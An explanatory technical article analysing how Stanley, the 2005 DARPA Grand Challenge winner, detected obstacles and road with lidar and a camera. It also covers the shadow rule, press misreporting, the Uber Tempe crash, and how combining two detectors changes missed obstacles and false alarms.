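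Press accounts misreported what the figures measured. *Robo-Race Winner Got Smart* said that Stanley had wrongly taken 12 percent of the "objects" in front of it for obstacles, and that training cut this to one object in 50,000. One in 50,000 is indeed 0.002 percent, but it is a share of ground area, and most of that ground had no object on it. Marking an eighth of a bare road as blocked is a measurement problem, whereas a car that misjudges one object in eight seems to have trouble recognizing things, and a reader will naturally wonder which things, with shadows an obvious candidate.

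The magazine article that first mentioned the shadows gives the improved rate as 0.00002 percent, which is a hundred times too low. The correct rate is 0.002 percent, or 0.00002 as a fraction, so someone most likely added a percent sign to the fraction.

### Why 22 percent is not a detection rate

A detection rate is the share of real obstacles that a detector finds. The strips were mostly flat ground, which a good detector should leave unmarked, so even a perfect detector would score far below 100 percent on them. The exact figure is unknown because the team didn't check by hand what the strips contained.

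The figures support a limited comparison between the old test and the new one. If the tuned detector also raised almost no false alarms beside the road, then nearly all of the 22.0 percent it marked was real, and obstacles filled at least 22 percent of the strips. The marked total fell by 0.6 points with the new test. Even if all of that drop was real obstacle, the new test lost less than 3 percent of the obstacle area, so the team did not achieve its low false-alarm rate by making the detector miss most obstacles.

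The detector could still have become worse at finding small obstacles. If each strip was as wide as the car, 0.6 percent of the strips' area is more than 400 cells per mile, enough to contain many fence posts and football-sized rocks. Comparing the detector with the old rule also can't show how many obstacles both missed.

The figure also changed surprisingly little. More than half the strip area was flat, so if the old rule had raised false alarms there as often as on the road, removing them should have lowered the total by at least 6 points. Perhaps false alarms were much rarer beside the road, which would weaken the argument for why the crude labels do no harm. Or perhaps the tuned rule found many real obstacles that the old one had missed, which could happen if the search lowered the height threshold. The published numbers fit both explanations.

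The journal article gives no rate of missed obstacles, and this procedure could not have produced one. Thrun and colleagues report an accuracy of nearly 100 percent in their shorter paper, but that doesn't establish the miss rate, because a detector can miss many obstacles and still have high accuracy when obstacles are rare. If one cell in a hundred holds an obstacle, a detector that never marks anything is right 99 percent of the time.

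### Obstacles the driver avoided

The driver's job was to avoid obstacles, so the log contains no example of the car hitting one. This limits what can be learned from such driving, however much of it is logged.

If there is a rock in the middle of the road, the driver steers around it, so its cells never get the drivable label. They probably don't get the obstacle label either, because the rock lies close beside the track, in the gap before the strip begins. In that case, whether the detector finds the rock has no effect on the score, even though hitting it could end a race. A fence post inside the strip does count, but it fills only a cell or two out of tens of thousands. Parameters that miss every post in the log could therefore score better if they slightly lower the false-alarm rate.

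Drivers also steer around things that a car could drive over, such as tall grass. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that Stanley's software could not tell tall grass from rocks. More logs would not have helped, because the test uses only height and the labels record only where somebody chose to drive.

The pose error also depends on how the car moves, and a person drives differently from a computer. The team saw such a difference in the module that set Stanley's speed on rough ground. They fitted its two parameters, the largest shock the car should accept and the rate at which it should speed up again afterward, to a recording of a human driver. Stanley slowed down in the same places as the person but, by design, braked much harder to protect the car from the next bump. Hard braking tips the nose down, so the robot may have produced tilt changes that were rare in the logs used to tune its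 obstacle detector.

Human driving is much more useful for learning speed than for learning obstacle detection. A driver who slows down on a washboard road directly demonstrates the right speed for that ground, but when a driver steers around a rock, nothing in the log identifies the rock in the lidar data from 20 meters away unless somebody labels it afterward.

The team could have measured missed obstacles without much trouble, using the same objects it used to calibrate the lidars. It could have driven toward them at different speeds, over smooth and rough ground, and counted how often the map marked them in time. This would have given a detection rate for each size of object.

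The qualifying event before the 2005 race came closest to such a test. Stanley made four runs, avoided every obstacle on the course, and was the only vehicle to clear all 50 gates in every run. This is evidence that the detector could find obstacles, but four runs on one course are a small sample, and at least some of the obstacles were hay bales, which are far easier to detect than a rock barely taller than the threshold.

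### Miles between failures

The team measured progress mainly by the mean distance between catastrophic failures, defined as those that required the human driver on board to intervene. Thrun and colleagues put this distance at about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley had no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, which began on September 27.

The milestones in the Stanford Racing Team's own technical paper fill in some of the details:

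| Date | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2004 | Start of the 2004 race course | 8.5 miles before the run had to end |
| April 11, 2005 | An easy section of the 2004 course | Five miles at an average of 25 mph, avoiding obstacles |
| July 16, 2005 | The 2004 course without its public roads | Six failures, each bad enough to end a race |
| August 20, 2005 | Unpaved terrain | 140 miles without interruption at just over 22 mph |

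On its first day of driving itself in the desert, Stanley went farther than any robot had in the 2004 race. The 20-mile figure probably comes from the July run, which had six failures on a course of somewhat less than 142 miles, or about one every 20 miles.

The improvement after July was large, and the record is more credible because a testing group with no members from the software group was responsible for the tests. But learning doesn't explain the whole improvement. The failures included hardware faults, for example in the power system, and the team was debugging everything at once.

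No published source gives the date the tuned detector went into the car. At 4,500 false cells a mile, the simple rule would have put about a hundred car-wide phantom obstacles in the car's path every mile, and the car could not have gone 20 miles between failures with that many. By July, Stanley was probably running something better than the simple rule, or driving on easier ground than the reference data came from.

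The terrain also changed, from the 2004 course in the Mojave, which the car drove in July, to Arizona, where the team tested full time from the beginning of August. The 418 miles included a single 200-mile run, driven in laps of one course. Repeating a course is a good way to find parts that overheat or programs that slowly run out of memory, but it exposes the car to far fewer new rocks, bends and bumps than 200 miles of unfamiliar desert.

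Miles without a failure are also weak evidence about missed obstacles, because Stanley could avoid most obstacles without detecting them. Rocks, brush and fence posts on desert roads are mostly along the sides. The software estimated the edges of the road and kept the car near the middle, and Thrun and colleagues write that this alone avoided the vast majority of natural obstacles. Under these conditions, a detector could miss a fair number of rocks without anyone having to grab the wheel. Even for the car's driving as a whole, 418 miles without a failure put only a loose upper limit on the failure rate.

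### The laser data stalls on race day

Early in the race, the stream of laser data stopped 17 times, for between 300 and 1,100 milliseconds each time, which the team had not expected. Almost all of these stops happened between mile 22 and mile 35. The late data received wrong time stamps, and phantom obstacles appeared in the map.

Four of the stalls led to significant swerves. At mile 22.37 Stanley briefly drove up on the berm beside the road. In another case it swerved on an open lake bed where there was nothing to avoid. The car also slowed several times in this stretch. After mile 37.85 there was only one more stall, at mile 120.66, and it had no visible effect on the driving.

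Thrun and colleagues write that the car was "at no point" in jeopardy, because the berm it climbed was drivable, and that the main cost was lost time. That is true of the places where the car swerved. One swerve took it 10.7 meters from the center line of the course, its largest deviation of the day. The corridor was 3 meters wide at its narrowest. In Beer Bottle Pass, near the end of the route, the team suspected that driving 66 centimeters farther to the left would have been fatal in many places. Nothing in the software prevented the stalls from happening in the pass, so Stanley was lucky that they came early. By the standard the team used in testing, a safety driver might well have intervened at least once, and the run of failure-free miles would have ended at mile 22 of the race.

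The cause was the way the software time-stamped sensor data. Stanley's programs each ran at their own pace, with no central process to coordinate them, and used time stamps to match each laser measurement with the car's pose when it was taken. The modules that received the data stamped it on receipt, so a measurement that arrived half a second late was matched with the wrong pose.

Suppose the car's pitch changes by one degree during such a delay. A point 20 meters ahead then appears about 35 centimeters too high or too low. The software compares it with an accurate point in the same cell, stamped one second earlier. With the invented drift figures used for the time-dependent test, the software marks an obstacle if two points stamped one second apart differ by about 25 centimeters or more, so it marks one here on flat ground. It would ignore a 35-centimeter error only if the stamps were nearly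 four seconds apart.

The error depends on the length of the delay, which the test does not include. The model assumes that the time stamps are right and that the pose estimate drifts slowly around the true pose. During a stall, the pose estimate may be excellent, but the software looks up the pose for the wrong moment.

A delay can also create a false obstacle that no height test could reject. In a bend, the berm on the outside of the curve lies straight ahead of the car. Half a second later the car has moved several meters and turned. If the software uses this new pose to locate the old measurements, it places the berm on the road, at the correct height but in the wrong position. This can't explain the swerve on the lake bed, where there was no berm, but it may have contributed to the other swerves.

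More tuning would not have solved the problem, because the search could only adjust the model's existing parameters, not add a variable for delay. If the training logs contained no stalls, the search had no data from which to account for them. If the logs did contain some, the search could only have raised the height threshold or the drift rate, which would have made the detector less sensitive over the whole course to handle a fault that lasted a few seconds in total.

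Stavens and Thrun's paper on their later roughness estimator lists both latency and pose error as reasons why laser points may be imprecise. They fit these errors with a polynomial, using the shocks recorded by the car's accelerometers as labels. Shocks are better labels than a driver's choice of path because they show how the ground affected the car, but they too exist only for ground the car has driven over.

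For long stalls, a runtime monitor would have been simpler. This is a separate check on a running component that triggers a safer behavior when the component's assumptions fail. Stanley had a program that restarted stalled sensors, but these stalls ended by themselves in about a second or less. A lidar that sweeps 75 times a second should deliver data every 13 milliseconds, so a gap of 300 milliseconds is easy to detect. The software could have discarded the late sweeps and slowed the car until fresh ones arrived.

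## The camera road finder and its shadow rule

Even when the laser data arrived on time, the lasers' reliable range of about 22 meters was only enough to avoid obstacles at up to 25 miles per hour. Based on the 2004 course, Thrun and colleagues estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 miles per hour, so they added a color camera to find clear road farther ahead.

Braking distances show why 22 meters was too short. A car at speed v with a constant deceleration a stops after

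distance = v² / (2a)

Assuming an illustrative deceleration of 4 meters per second squared on dirt, the car stops from 25 miles per hour in about 16 meters. If an obstacle first appears at 22 meters, that leaves 6 meters, or roughly half a second, for the software to react. From 35 miles per hour, the car needs a little over 30 meters to stop, so it would hit the same obstacle at about 19 miles per hour even if it braked instantly. A swerve might still avoid the obstacle, but a sharp swerve at 35 miles per hour on loose gravel can end in a skid.

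The team also had two radar sensors with a range of 200 meters, which worked well in testing on large objects such as abandoned vehicles. But at the qualifying event, the radar's driver software repeatedly caused problems and sometimes stalled the computer that ran it. The team raced without the radar, partly because the camera would very likely detect anything that large. This left only the camera to cover the road beyond lidar range.

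### Learning the road's color from the lidar map

The road's color in the camera image changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so no fixed description of it would have worked for the whole course. The team therefore had the software relearn the color repeatedly while the car drove. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) describes the method in detail. "Self-supervised" means that the car's own software supplied the training labels, in this case from the lidar map. Unlike the tuning of the height test, this training did not use human driving.

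For each new image, the software went through these steps:

1. It found a four-sided patch in the lidar map, typically 10 to 20 meters ahead, in which every cell was drivable.
2. It projected the patch into the camera image and took the pixels inside as examples of road.
3. It summarized the colors of those pixels with a few Gaussians.
4. It used these to update its stored color models or to add new ones.
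5. It removed the sky, then marked every remaining pixel whose color was close to a stored model.
6. It accepted as road only the marked regions that were connected to the patch.

A pixel's red, green and blue values are its coordinates in a three-dimensional color space, where the pixels of a dirt road form one or more clouds. A Gaussian describes a cloud by its mean color and its covariance, which describes how far the colors spread and in which directions. One road may need several Gaussians, for example one for pale wheel ruts and one for the darker gravel between them. The software also stored the number of pixels used to fit each Gaussian.

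To decide whether a fresh Gaussian matched a stored one, the software computed

d = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ is a mean color and Σ a covariance. This is the squared difference between the two colors, measured against how much both of them scatter.

Suppose, using invented numbers and brightness alone, that a stored model of sunlit dirt has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10. A new sunlit sample with a mean of 140 and the same standard deviation gives d = 10² / (100 + 100) = 0.5. A shaded sample with a mean of 40 and the same standard deviation gives d = 110² / (100 + 100) = 60.5. If the software accepts matches up to d = 1, it merges the sunlit sample into the stored model and saves the shaded one as a new model.

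The software merged a fresh sample into a stored model by averaging the two, weighted by their pixel counts. If the stored model represents 9,000 pixels and the fresh sample 1,000, the new mean is 149. After each update, the software multiplied the counts by a factor below one, so old pixels gradually lost weight. With a factor of 0.99 and 12 images a second, they would lose half their weight in about six seconds. When the memory was full, a new model replaced the one with the lowest count.

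The software could therefore adapt at two speeds. Merging slowly shifted the existing models as the sun climbed, while a new model took effect almost at once when the road surface changed. When the car drove from pavement onto grass at the qualifying event, the software began marking the grass as drivable in less than a second, while still rejecting the hay bales on it.

Step 6 rules out areas that match the road's color but aren't connected to the patch. Bare sand behind a line of bushes, for example, may match perfectly, but the car can't reach it without driving through the bushes. The step also means that a strip of unfamiliar color right across the road cuts off everything behind it.

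### Control over speed but not steering

The software transferred the result to an overhead map that could extend more than 70 meters ahead. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so this step assumed the ground was flat, as the Stanford Racing Team noted in its paper before the race. For a camera two meters above level ground, a spot 40 meters away lies 2.9 degrees below the horizon. A tilt error of half a degree would put it at 34 or 48 meters on the map. The small tilt errors that created false steps in the lidar data therefore also changed distances on the camera map.

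In that pre-race design, lidar, camera and radar data all went into a single drivability map. By the time of the journal article, each sensor had its own map, and the team used the camera's map only to set speed. Thrun and colleagues explain that some color changes are natural even on flat ground. At the qualifying event, for example, the software rejected the grass ahead while the car was still on pavement, although the car could easily drive on grass. If the camera's map had also controlled steering, the car might have tried to avoid the grass.

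If the camera software found no drivable corridor out to 40 meters, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour, slow enough for the lidar to handle whatever was there.

The braking formula shows that 40 meters was a sensible choice. At 4 meters per second squared, slowing from 35 mph to 25 mph takes about 15 meters. A car that starts braking 40 meters from an obstacle therefore reaches 25 mph with 25 meters to go, just before the obstacle comes within lidar range. The camera could raise the speed limit above the 25 mph of a lidar-only car or bring it back down to 25 mph, but it could not stop the car or move it sideways.

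### The shadow rule

Shadows were a familiar problem in camera-based driving well before Stanley. Crisman and Thorpe, in *UNSCARF*, a paper on a color vision system for unmarked roads, listed strong shadows among the conditions that made many road-following systems fail. Dahlkamp and colleagues accordingly wrote a step that could remove shadows from the image. It treated a pixel as shadow if

- its brightness was below a set minimum, and
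- its blue value was higher than both its red and its green value.

The rule has a sound physical basis. Shaded ground gets much of its light from the open sky, which is bluer than direct sunlight, so it tends to look darker and bluer. But the programmers wrote the rule by hand, and neither the logs of human driving nor the patches from the lidar map could change it.

This example uses invented numbers to show where such a rule works and where it fails. Direct sun delivers 100 units each of red, green and blue light, while shade receives 10, 12 and 16. Gray gravel reflects 30 percent of every color, and brown dirt reflects 40 percent of the red, 30 of the green and 20 of the blue. A dark blue plastic drum reflects 3, 4 and 10 percent. The rule's brightness minimum is an average of 8 units.

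| Surface | Red | Green | Blue | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray gravel in sun | 30 | 30 | 30 | Not shadow |
| Gray gravel in shade | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | Shadow |
| Brown dirt in sun | 40 | 30 | 20 | Not shadow |
| Brown dirt in shade | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | Not shadow (wrong) |
| Dark blue drum in sun | 3 | 4 | 10 | Shadow (wrong) |

The rule misses shadows on brown dirt because the dirt absorbs most of the extra blue light. The blue light in the shade would have to be more than twice as strong as the red for the rule to detect a shadow on this dirt. With the drum, the rule makes the opposite error and discards part of a real obstacle.

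Dahlkamp and colleagues report that their system had trouble when a long shadow crossed the road, and they disabled shadow removal for the race. The connection requirement probably explains part of the trouble. Even if the rule identifies every shaded pixel, discarding them leaves a gap across the road, and the software can't connect the ground beyond the gap to the patch in front. The rule would be more useful where shade covers only part of the training patch, because it would keep dark colors out of the road models.

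The only part of Stanley's software written specifically for shadows was a hand-coded threshold, and it was off when the car won. The best-known magazine account, Joshua Davis's *Say Hello to Stanley* (Wired, January 2006), instead says that the team had the computer compare its reading of the road with the way a human drove, after which the car "started to ignore shadows". But the team used the logs of human driving to tune the lidar detector, not the camera software. The camera software did, in a sense, learn to accept shaded ground, but it learned this from the lidar map as the car drove, whenever the training patch fell on shade.

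According to the same article, the camera let Stanley "steer confidently" at up to 45 miles per hour. Stanley did not use the camera to steer, and its top speed in the race was 38 miles per hour.

Davis also writes that one robot in the 2004 race "veered off the road to avoid a shadow", but doesn't name the robot or give a source for the diagnosis. The claim could be true of one of the robots whose failures nobody has explained.

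### What happens at the edge of a shadow

When shadow removal is off, the color models and the speed rule determine how Stanley responds to a shadow. Suppose the car is driving at 35 mph on a sunlit road, and a tall rock casts a shadow across the full width of the road ahead. The training patch has contained only sunlit dirt for some time.

The dark band matches none of the stored colors, so the software marks it as undrivable. It also rejects the sunlit road on the far side, which has the right color but isn't connected to the training patch. Once the shadow is less than 40 meters away, the car brakes to 25 mph. The lidars still measure flat ground, and the car stays on course. At about 20 meters, the training patch begins to cover the shaded dirt, and the software adds a color model for it. The road beyond is then connected again, and the car speeds up.

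If the software takes a second to adapt and the car accelerates gently, the car loses a little over a second in total. Passengers would feel it brake for no apparent reason. A shadow can't make the car swerve, because that would require an obstacle in the lidar map, and a shadow can't put one there.

The new model stays in memory for a while, so the software may accept the next shadow as road immediately. But it can now also mistake a dark rock of about the same color for road. That error is more dangerous than rejecting a shadow because it keeps the speed limit high.

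### Tests of the camera software

Before settling on the Gaussian method, the team compared it with boosting, which learns from examples of both road and non-road. Boosting combines many very simple tests, such as whether a pixel's red value exceeds some number, into one weighted vote. Thrun and colleagues tested both methods on data from the 2004 course that neither had learned from, and measured the percentage of drivable ground that each recognized as drivable.

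| Distance ahead | Boosting, flat desert | Gaussians, flat desert | Boosting, mountains | Gaussians, mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 93.25 | 90.46 | 80.43 | 88.32 |
| 20–35 m | 95.90 | 91.18 | 76.76 | 86.65 |
| 35–50 m | 94.63 | 87.97 | 70.83 | 80.11 |
| Over 50 m | 87.13 | 69.42 | 52.68 | 54.89 |
| False positives, all distances | 3.44 | 3.70 | 0.50 | 2.60 |

In the last row, a false positive is undrivable ground that the software accepted as road, because these programs detect road rather than obstacles. In an obstacle detector, the same error would be a missed obstacle.

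Boosting did better on flat desert roads. In the mountains the Gaussians found more of the road but also accepted about five times as much undrivable ground. Thrun and colleagues found neither method conclusively better. They chose the Gaussians because boosting needs examples of undrivable terrain, and a flat, open lake bed may have none.

At 35 to 50 meters, which includes the distance that mattered for the speed rule, the chosen method missed about 12 percent of the road in flat desert and 20 percent in the mountains. The effect on speed depends on where the missed pixels were, because a thin band across the road slows the car, while a ragged strip along the edge doesn't. The table doesn't separate sun from shade, so it doesn't show how many misses came from shadows.

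Dahlkamp and colleagues report another test, in which the car drove a loop and avoided 180 of 181 obstacles. The obstacles were the same two bins each time, so the car drove about 90 laps past both. The result is good evidence that the system was repeatable, but it provides very little evidence about objects of other shapes and colors. A bin usually stands out from the ground, which is the easiest case for a program that works by color. Avoiding an obstacle also depends on the planner and the brakes, so the score isn't a detection rate for the camera.

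During the race, the camera software detected a large object from 40 meters away, nearly twice the range of the lidars. The object was H1ghlander, the Carnegie Mellon robot that Stanley passed at mile 101.5.

According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, the software could not detect a brown object on brown dirt unless the object cast a shadow. Shadows were therefore useful to this system as well as troublesome, since a dark patch beside a boulder could be the only sign of the boulder in the image. A working shadow rule would have removed that sign. It would have prevented some needless braking but caused the system to miss more obstacles, much as a higher height threshold would have done for the lidar.

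Excluding the camera from steering decisions did not protect the car from this kind of miss. If the software classified a brown boulder as road, the car could approach it at 35 miles per hour with no radar to check the camera's result, and the lidar would detect the boulder only at 22 meters. The car would then have to swerve because it would be too close to stop.

### Eleven minutes

Stanley finished in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes. Thrun and colleagues calculate that without the camera it would have been limited to 25 miles per hour all day and would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes. Dahlkamp and colleagues write in their abstract that the race logs prove the car could not have won without computer vision. The journal article is more cautious, stating that Stanley would "possibly" have finished behind Sandstorm. That wording is better, because Sandstorm's average of 18.6 miles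 per hour over 132 miles also comes to about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and the race would have been too close to call.

A saving of 11 minutes implies that Stanley went faster than 25 miles per hour over only a small part of the course, about 28 miles if it was going 30 miles per hour or 16 miles if it was going 35. For most of the day, DARPA's speed limits, the curves and the rough ground kept the car slow regardless of what the camera showed.

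The camera also held the car to 25 miles per hour for 13.1 percent of the distance, or about 17 miles. Dahlkamp and colleagues report 14.0 percent of the time, which doesn't quite fit, because 17 miles at that speed would take only 10 percent of Stanley's time. The slowdowns were common by either measure. The camera's output affected the speed over roughly 33 to 45 miles, and it slowed the car on about 40 to 50 percent of that distance.

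Neither figure is broken down by cause. A bend, a crest, a change of surface or a shadow can all shorten the visible corridor. Shadows could have added at most about 12 minutes, assuming they caused the slow driving on all 17 of those miles and the car could otherwise have driven them at 35 mph.

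## Combining a threshold detector with a learned classifier

Stanley's team let the learned camera software change the car's speed but not its path. They could instead have made the car react to an alarm from either detector, or only when lidar and camera agreed, or they could have let the camera cancel lidar alarms. Depending on the arrangement, a car with the same two detectors can brake constantly or drive into rocks. One program can also label training data for another, as Stanley's lidar map did for the camera.

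### What each rule does to the errors

Suppose a threshold detector misses a share m₁ of obstacles and raises false alarms on a share f₁ of clear cells, and the corresponding shares for a learned classifier are m₂ and f₂. The formulas are simplest when the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one program doesn't change the chance that the other makes the same mistake. The last two columns use invented rates, in which the detector misses 1 percent of obstacles, the classifier misses 2 percent, and each raises false alarms on 5 percent of clear cells.

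| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms | Misses in the example | False alarms in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | m₁ | f₁ | 1% | 5% |
| Either may raise the alarm | m₁ × m₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂ | 0.02% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | m₁ + m₂ − m₁ × m₂ | f₁ × f₂ | 2.98% | 0.25% |

Each rule makes one kind of error much rarer and the other more common, so a team can make either rule look excellent by reporting only the error that became rarer.

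If the classifier may cancel the detector's alarms, what matters is the share a of false alarms it cancels and the share b of true ones:

- false alarms = f₁ × (1 − a)
- missed obstacles = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × b

This is the both-must-agree rule under another name, because an alarm stands only if the classifier agrees with the detector. The name matters because a team that thinks of its classifier as a filter for false alarms will probably measure a and may forget to measure b. These two formulas hold even if the detector and classifier aren't independent, as long as the team measures a and b on the detector's actual alarms.

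A classifier that only changes speed leaves the detector's alarms alone, but it can still do harm by keeping the speed up. Say that a car hits 0.1 percent of the obstacles in its path at 25 miles per hour and 5 percent at 35, and that its camera misses 10 percent of them. The car slows down for the other 90 percent, so it hits

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

That is far better than always driving at 35, but about 85 percent of the remaining collisions result from misses by the camera, which had no role in steering.

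### A shadow classifier that can cancel alarms

The popular account of Stanley suggests keeping the threshold detector and training a classifier to recognize shadows and cancel the alarms they cause. In an example with illustrative numbers, a route has 10,000 cells with obstacles and a million clear ones. The detector misses 1 percent of the obstacles and falsely alarms on 5 percent of the clear cells. The classifier cancels 95 percent of the false alarms and 2 percent of the true alarms.

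| | Detector alone | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 50,000 (5%) | 2,500 (0.25%) |
| Missed obstacles | 100 (1%) | 298 (2.98%) |

Passengers would notice immediately that the car had stopped braking when nothing was in its way, but they would be unaware of the 198 extra missed obstacles until the car hit one.

The average of about 3 percent also doesn't show where the misses occur. When a classifier that cancels alarms on dark ground cancels a true alarm, the obstacle will usually be in shadow. If a tenth of the obstacles are in shadow and all 198 wrong cancellations fall on them, the car misses 208 of 1,000 shaded obstacles, or 21 percent, but only 1 percent of those in the sun. On a road where half the obstacles are in shadow, the same software would miss about 11 percent of all obstacles.

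The classifier also has to recognize whatever causes the false alarms. Stanley's false alarms came from tilt errors, which are unrelated to light. If a tenth of the road lay in shadow, a tenth of the phantom obstacles would fall there, and the classifier could cancel only those. False alarms would drop from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent, while misses would still rise to 2.98 percent.

A safer version would not let the classifier cancel any alarm based on a reliable height measurement, since a shadow has no height. With a lidar detector, this rule would leave a shadow classifier almost no alarms to cancel. A shadow classifier makes more sense after a detector that uses camera images.

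### The Tempe crash

Uber tested a cruder form of alarm canceling on public roads. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of its automated test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's log in its final report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
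|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected her; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the software assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The classification changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle; every predicted path missed the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
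| 1.2 | 43.2 | It placed a bicycle fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; braking suppression began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ended; an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the wheel |

The sensors had detected something in the road 4.4 seconds before the software identified an emergency. Most of that delay came from how the software handled changes in classification. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the pedestrian was walking toward the car's lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

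The one-second suppression applied to any emergency that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the human operator was supposed to take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would set off extreme maneuvers. Needless hard braking can cause a car to be hit from behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. It is unclear from the report whether false alarms contributed to any of those 25.

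Even without the delay, which used up 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, another rule would have prevented hard braking. If the permitted braking could not avoid a collision entirely, the software did not brake hard to soften it. Without the delay, the car would have sounded its alert and begun its gentle slowdown a second earlier.

When the suppression began, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, full permitted braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to less than 20, if it had taken effect instantly. But Uber's software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 meters per second squared in each second. With that limit still in place, the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour even if braking had begun without the delay. The delay, the rule against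 braking merely to lessen a crash, and the limit on build-up were all meant to prevent sudden braking, and together they left the brakes nearly useless in an emergency.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected to doing so without adequate backup. The backup was the operator, who was watching a television show on a phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

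The car already had another backup, Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, which could brake for pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Leaving it on would have let either system start braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing group, also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

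Uber made that change afterward. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking. But by then the company was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this result is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 miles per hour in Tempe.

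### When both detectors fail together

Adding a second detector lowers the risk by the full amount in the formulas only if its errors are independent. If two programs fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With ρ = 0, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example from a quite different field that applies directly here. Two steps each fail 5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.298. Both fail together 1.67 percent of the time, 6.7 times as often as the 0.25 percent expected if the failures were independent. The chance that at least one fails is about 15 percent lower than under independence.

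If an alarm from either program is enough, correlated misses do serious harm, because this rule relies on the two programs seldom missing the same obstacle. If both programs must agree, correlated misses help slightly, because the more their misses overlap, the fewer obstacles are missed in total. The reverse is true of correlated false alarms, since a false alarm that both programs raise for the same bad reason passes the agreement test.

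In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector separately over the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labeled objects each one found. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share that both would miss if their errors were independent.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
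|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Part of the excess comes from distance, because both sensors have trouble detecting faraway objects. But the excess remains within every distance band, and it is proportionally largest within 10 meters, where a miss matters most. Hidden objects probably explain a good deal of it, since a pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both a camera and a lidar on the same roof.

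The miss rates count single moments, so they overstate how often a moving car would miss an object altogether, since it gets many chances to detect it. The study also leaves out false alarms. It doesn't cover light or weather, because the datasets describe those for a whole scene and not for each object, so it can't show whether shadows make the two detectors fail together.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, distinguishes faults that can fairly be assumed independent from those that can't. Sun that blinds a camera leaves a radar working. But a software fault that freezes or delays data before the programs combine it, or an outside disturbance that coincides with a worn or shifted sensor, can make the combination itself fail. Stanley's late laser data was a fault of this kind. Its pose estimate was also a shared cause, since the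 software used it both to build the lidar map and to relate that map to the camera image.

Detectors that use different algorithms can still fail together if they rely on the same sensor. The racing car in *HALO* (2025) runs a conventional ground detector and a neural network on data from its lidar, plus a separate radar detector. The network may find objects that the ground detector misses, but neither can find an object if the lidar returns nothing. The paper also reports that an intermediate detection threshold reduces both false alarms and misses but eliminates neither.

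Engineers can measure how often the detectors are wrong together. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines a score for systems that run several detectors side by side. The score is one minus the proportion of results in each image that all the detectors get wrong, averaged over the test images. A score near one means that for nearly every result, at least one detector is right, though the system still has to work out which one. The score depends on the test images, so a set without low sun can't reveal errors that low sun causes.

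### Errors that pass through automatic labels

A classifier trained on another program's labels can learn that program's mistakes. Suppose a flat gray rock 12 centimeters high lies in the patch of ground from which Stanley's camera software learns the road's color, a patch chosen because the lidar map marks it as drivable. The rock is below the height threshold, so the map marks its cells as drivable too, and the camera software uses its pixels as examples of road. A few pixels will hardly shift the average colors, but if the rock is large enough to get its own color model, the software will classify the same gray as road wherever it connects to the patch, including on a much taller boulder 40 meters ahead. The car then won't slow down for the boulder until the lidar detects it.

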